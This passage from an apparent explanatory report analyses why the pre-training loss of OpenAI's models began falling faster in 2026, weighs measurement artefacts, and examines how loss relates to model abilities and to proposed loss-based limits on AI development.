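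A power law with a fixed exponent could produce either the slow period or the fast one. Suppose reducible loss is always proportional to effective compute to the power −1/6, where effective compute is actual compute multiplied by all efficiency gains. At a given reducible loss, the yearly fall is then proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the same exponent, effective compute would have to go from doubling every year to growing 128-fold, which would be a remarkable change in investment or research.

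The total growth in effective compute depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which OpenAI has not published. Under the same assumption, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 15 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss were 0.5, about 50 times if it were 0.6, and about 1,800 times if it were 0.7.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, to separate the effect of larger budgets from other causes. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (about 170 times Chinchilla's budget), so budgets alone probably don't explain Anthropic's progress. But even a chart against compute would mix different training methods. Testing the power law requires several runs of different lengths with the same method, like those behind the Chinchilla formula.

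The figures give a minimum for how much GPT-4 still had to learn. If OpenAI's unreleased model hasn't memorised the test code, the floor for that code is no higher than the model's loss of 0.732. At least 0.18 of GPT-4's loss of 0.91, or about a fifth, was therefore reducible. That fifth includes any gain from a longer context, if the newer model had one. The Chinchilla refit gives a smaller share, 8%, for Chinchilla's capacity and data terms together, although the two figures concern very different text.

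### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

AI may already be speeding up the research behind these models. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites OpenAI's evidence that on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. Some researchers who worked on the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra said that key insights came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Pachocki expects that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027.

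The timing makes AI assistance a weak explanation for the break. The 23% figure dates from a month after the break, and the ideas behind a model released in early 2026 must be older still. AI assistance could more easily explain why the loss kept falling quickly later in the year.

OpenAI may instead have been catching up, which the forum user gw calls the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, with computing capacity it had not yet been able to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research, which fits this account.

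The flat part of the curve supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although almost three years separate them. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than either, so improvement was possible during those years. Anthropic's smaller change of pace also fits better with a cause specific to OpenAI than with one that affected the whole field equally.

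A gain in research speed should last, whereas catching up should eventually end. The unreleased OpenAI model is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is no sign of an end yet, but one more model could still be part of the catch-up.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the figures for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with later models. This error would not create a fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

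The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One worry is that the test set consists of code. Newer models train on more code, so they could have improved on it much faster than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. A small set can make every model's score too high or too low, but much of that error cancels out when models are compared on the same text.

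The learning rate may also distort the chart. Tissue and colleagues found that a cooldown lowers the loss by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 nats, more than the 0.022 by which OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before the break. If OpenAI measured some base models before a cooldown and others after it, the chart would show changes that had little to do with what the models had learned. Kaplan sees a related problem with using loss as a limit. According to 机器之心's summary, a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing the final decay of the learning rate.

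Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact. The loss fell by about 0.14 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, several times the effect of a cooldown, which supports this view. The most plausible explanation seems to be a combination of catching up and some faster research, with measurement problems mainly affecting the exact ratio between the two slopes.

### Small falls in loss and large changes in ability

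According to Pachocki, some abilities appear within narrow ranges of loss. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once their log-perplexity fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 they began to produce one solution after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be.

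Reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 nats per token raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token by only 4%, but such a small change could matter a great deal. Most tokens in a program or a proof are easy, so an average fall of 0.04 nats could mean that the loss on one token in 100 fell by 4 nats. Those could be the tokens where the model has to choose the right approach.

Errors also compound over long tasks. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the proof in 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 37%. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability, especially on problems that count only as solved or unsolved.

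The thresholds are weaker evidence than these mechanisms. OpenAI identified the first two after seeing what its models could do, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models that crossed the thresholds had also had more or better reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so the lower loss doesn't explain all of their improvement.

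Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's capability with almost no change in the base model's loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, but score 130 and 140.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

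Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Ivanov uses an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* to show why there can be no upper bound. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it, so its loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, but the model could still be extremely capable.

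Ivanov also estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted

ability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

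The constant c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points on the ECI (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

If the same were true of the most capable models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is true of them. Developers under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss, but they might also run out of improvements that a base model of that quality can support.

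Ivanov repeated the analysis with web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the estimate, and losses on the three kinds were strongly correlated. For the dispute about OpenAI's test set, this makes it less likely that a test on code gives a completely false picture, although it doesn't rule out that OpenAI put special emphasis on code.

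Loss and ability have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that ability began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared and models used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat at that time. In 2026 their loss began to fall much faster, but the rise in the ECI did not speed up as much.

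Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from METR researchers about the mismatch between the loss and capability scores of OpenAI's models. They suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Base-model loss doesn't capture this skill, because the model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning. A model with a mediocre base could therefore score well by reasoning at length, and a better base would add less to the score than its loss suggests. The mismatch may also come partly from the units, since a one-point gain on the ECI may not represent the same gain in ability at 130 as at 180.

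Gadre and colleagues found that predicting a single ability from loss is harder than predicting an average. Epoch AI found a recent example in WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which a model has only five attempts and no outside tools. Scores rose at a steady rate and did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

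Even on a single test, a model with lower loss can also have lower accuracy, because loss also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each model picks the one it gives the higher probability. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51, so it gets every question right with a loss of 0.67 nats. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth. Its loss is lower, at 0.33 nats, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.
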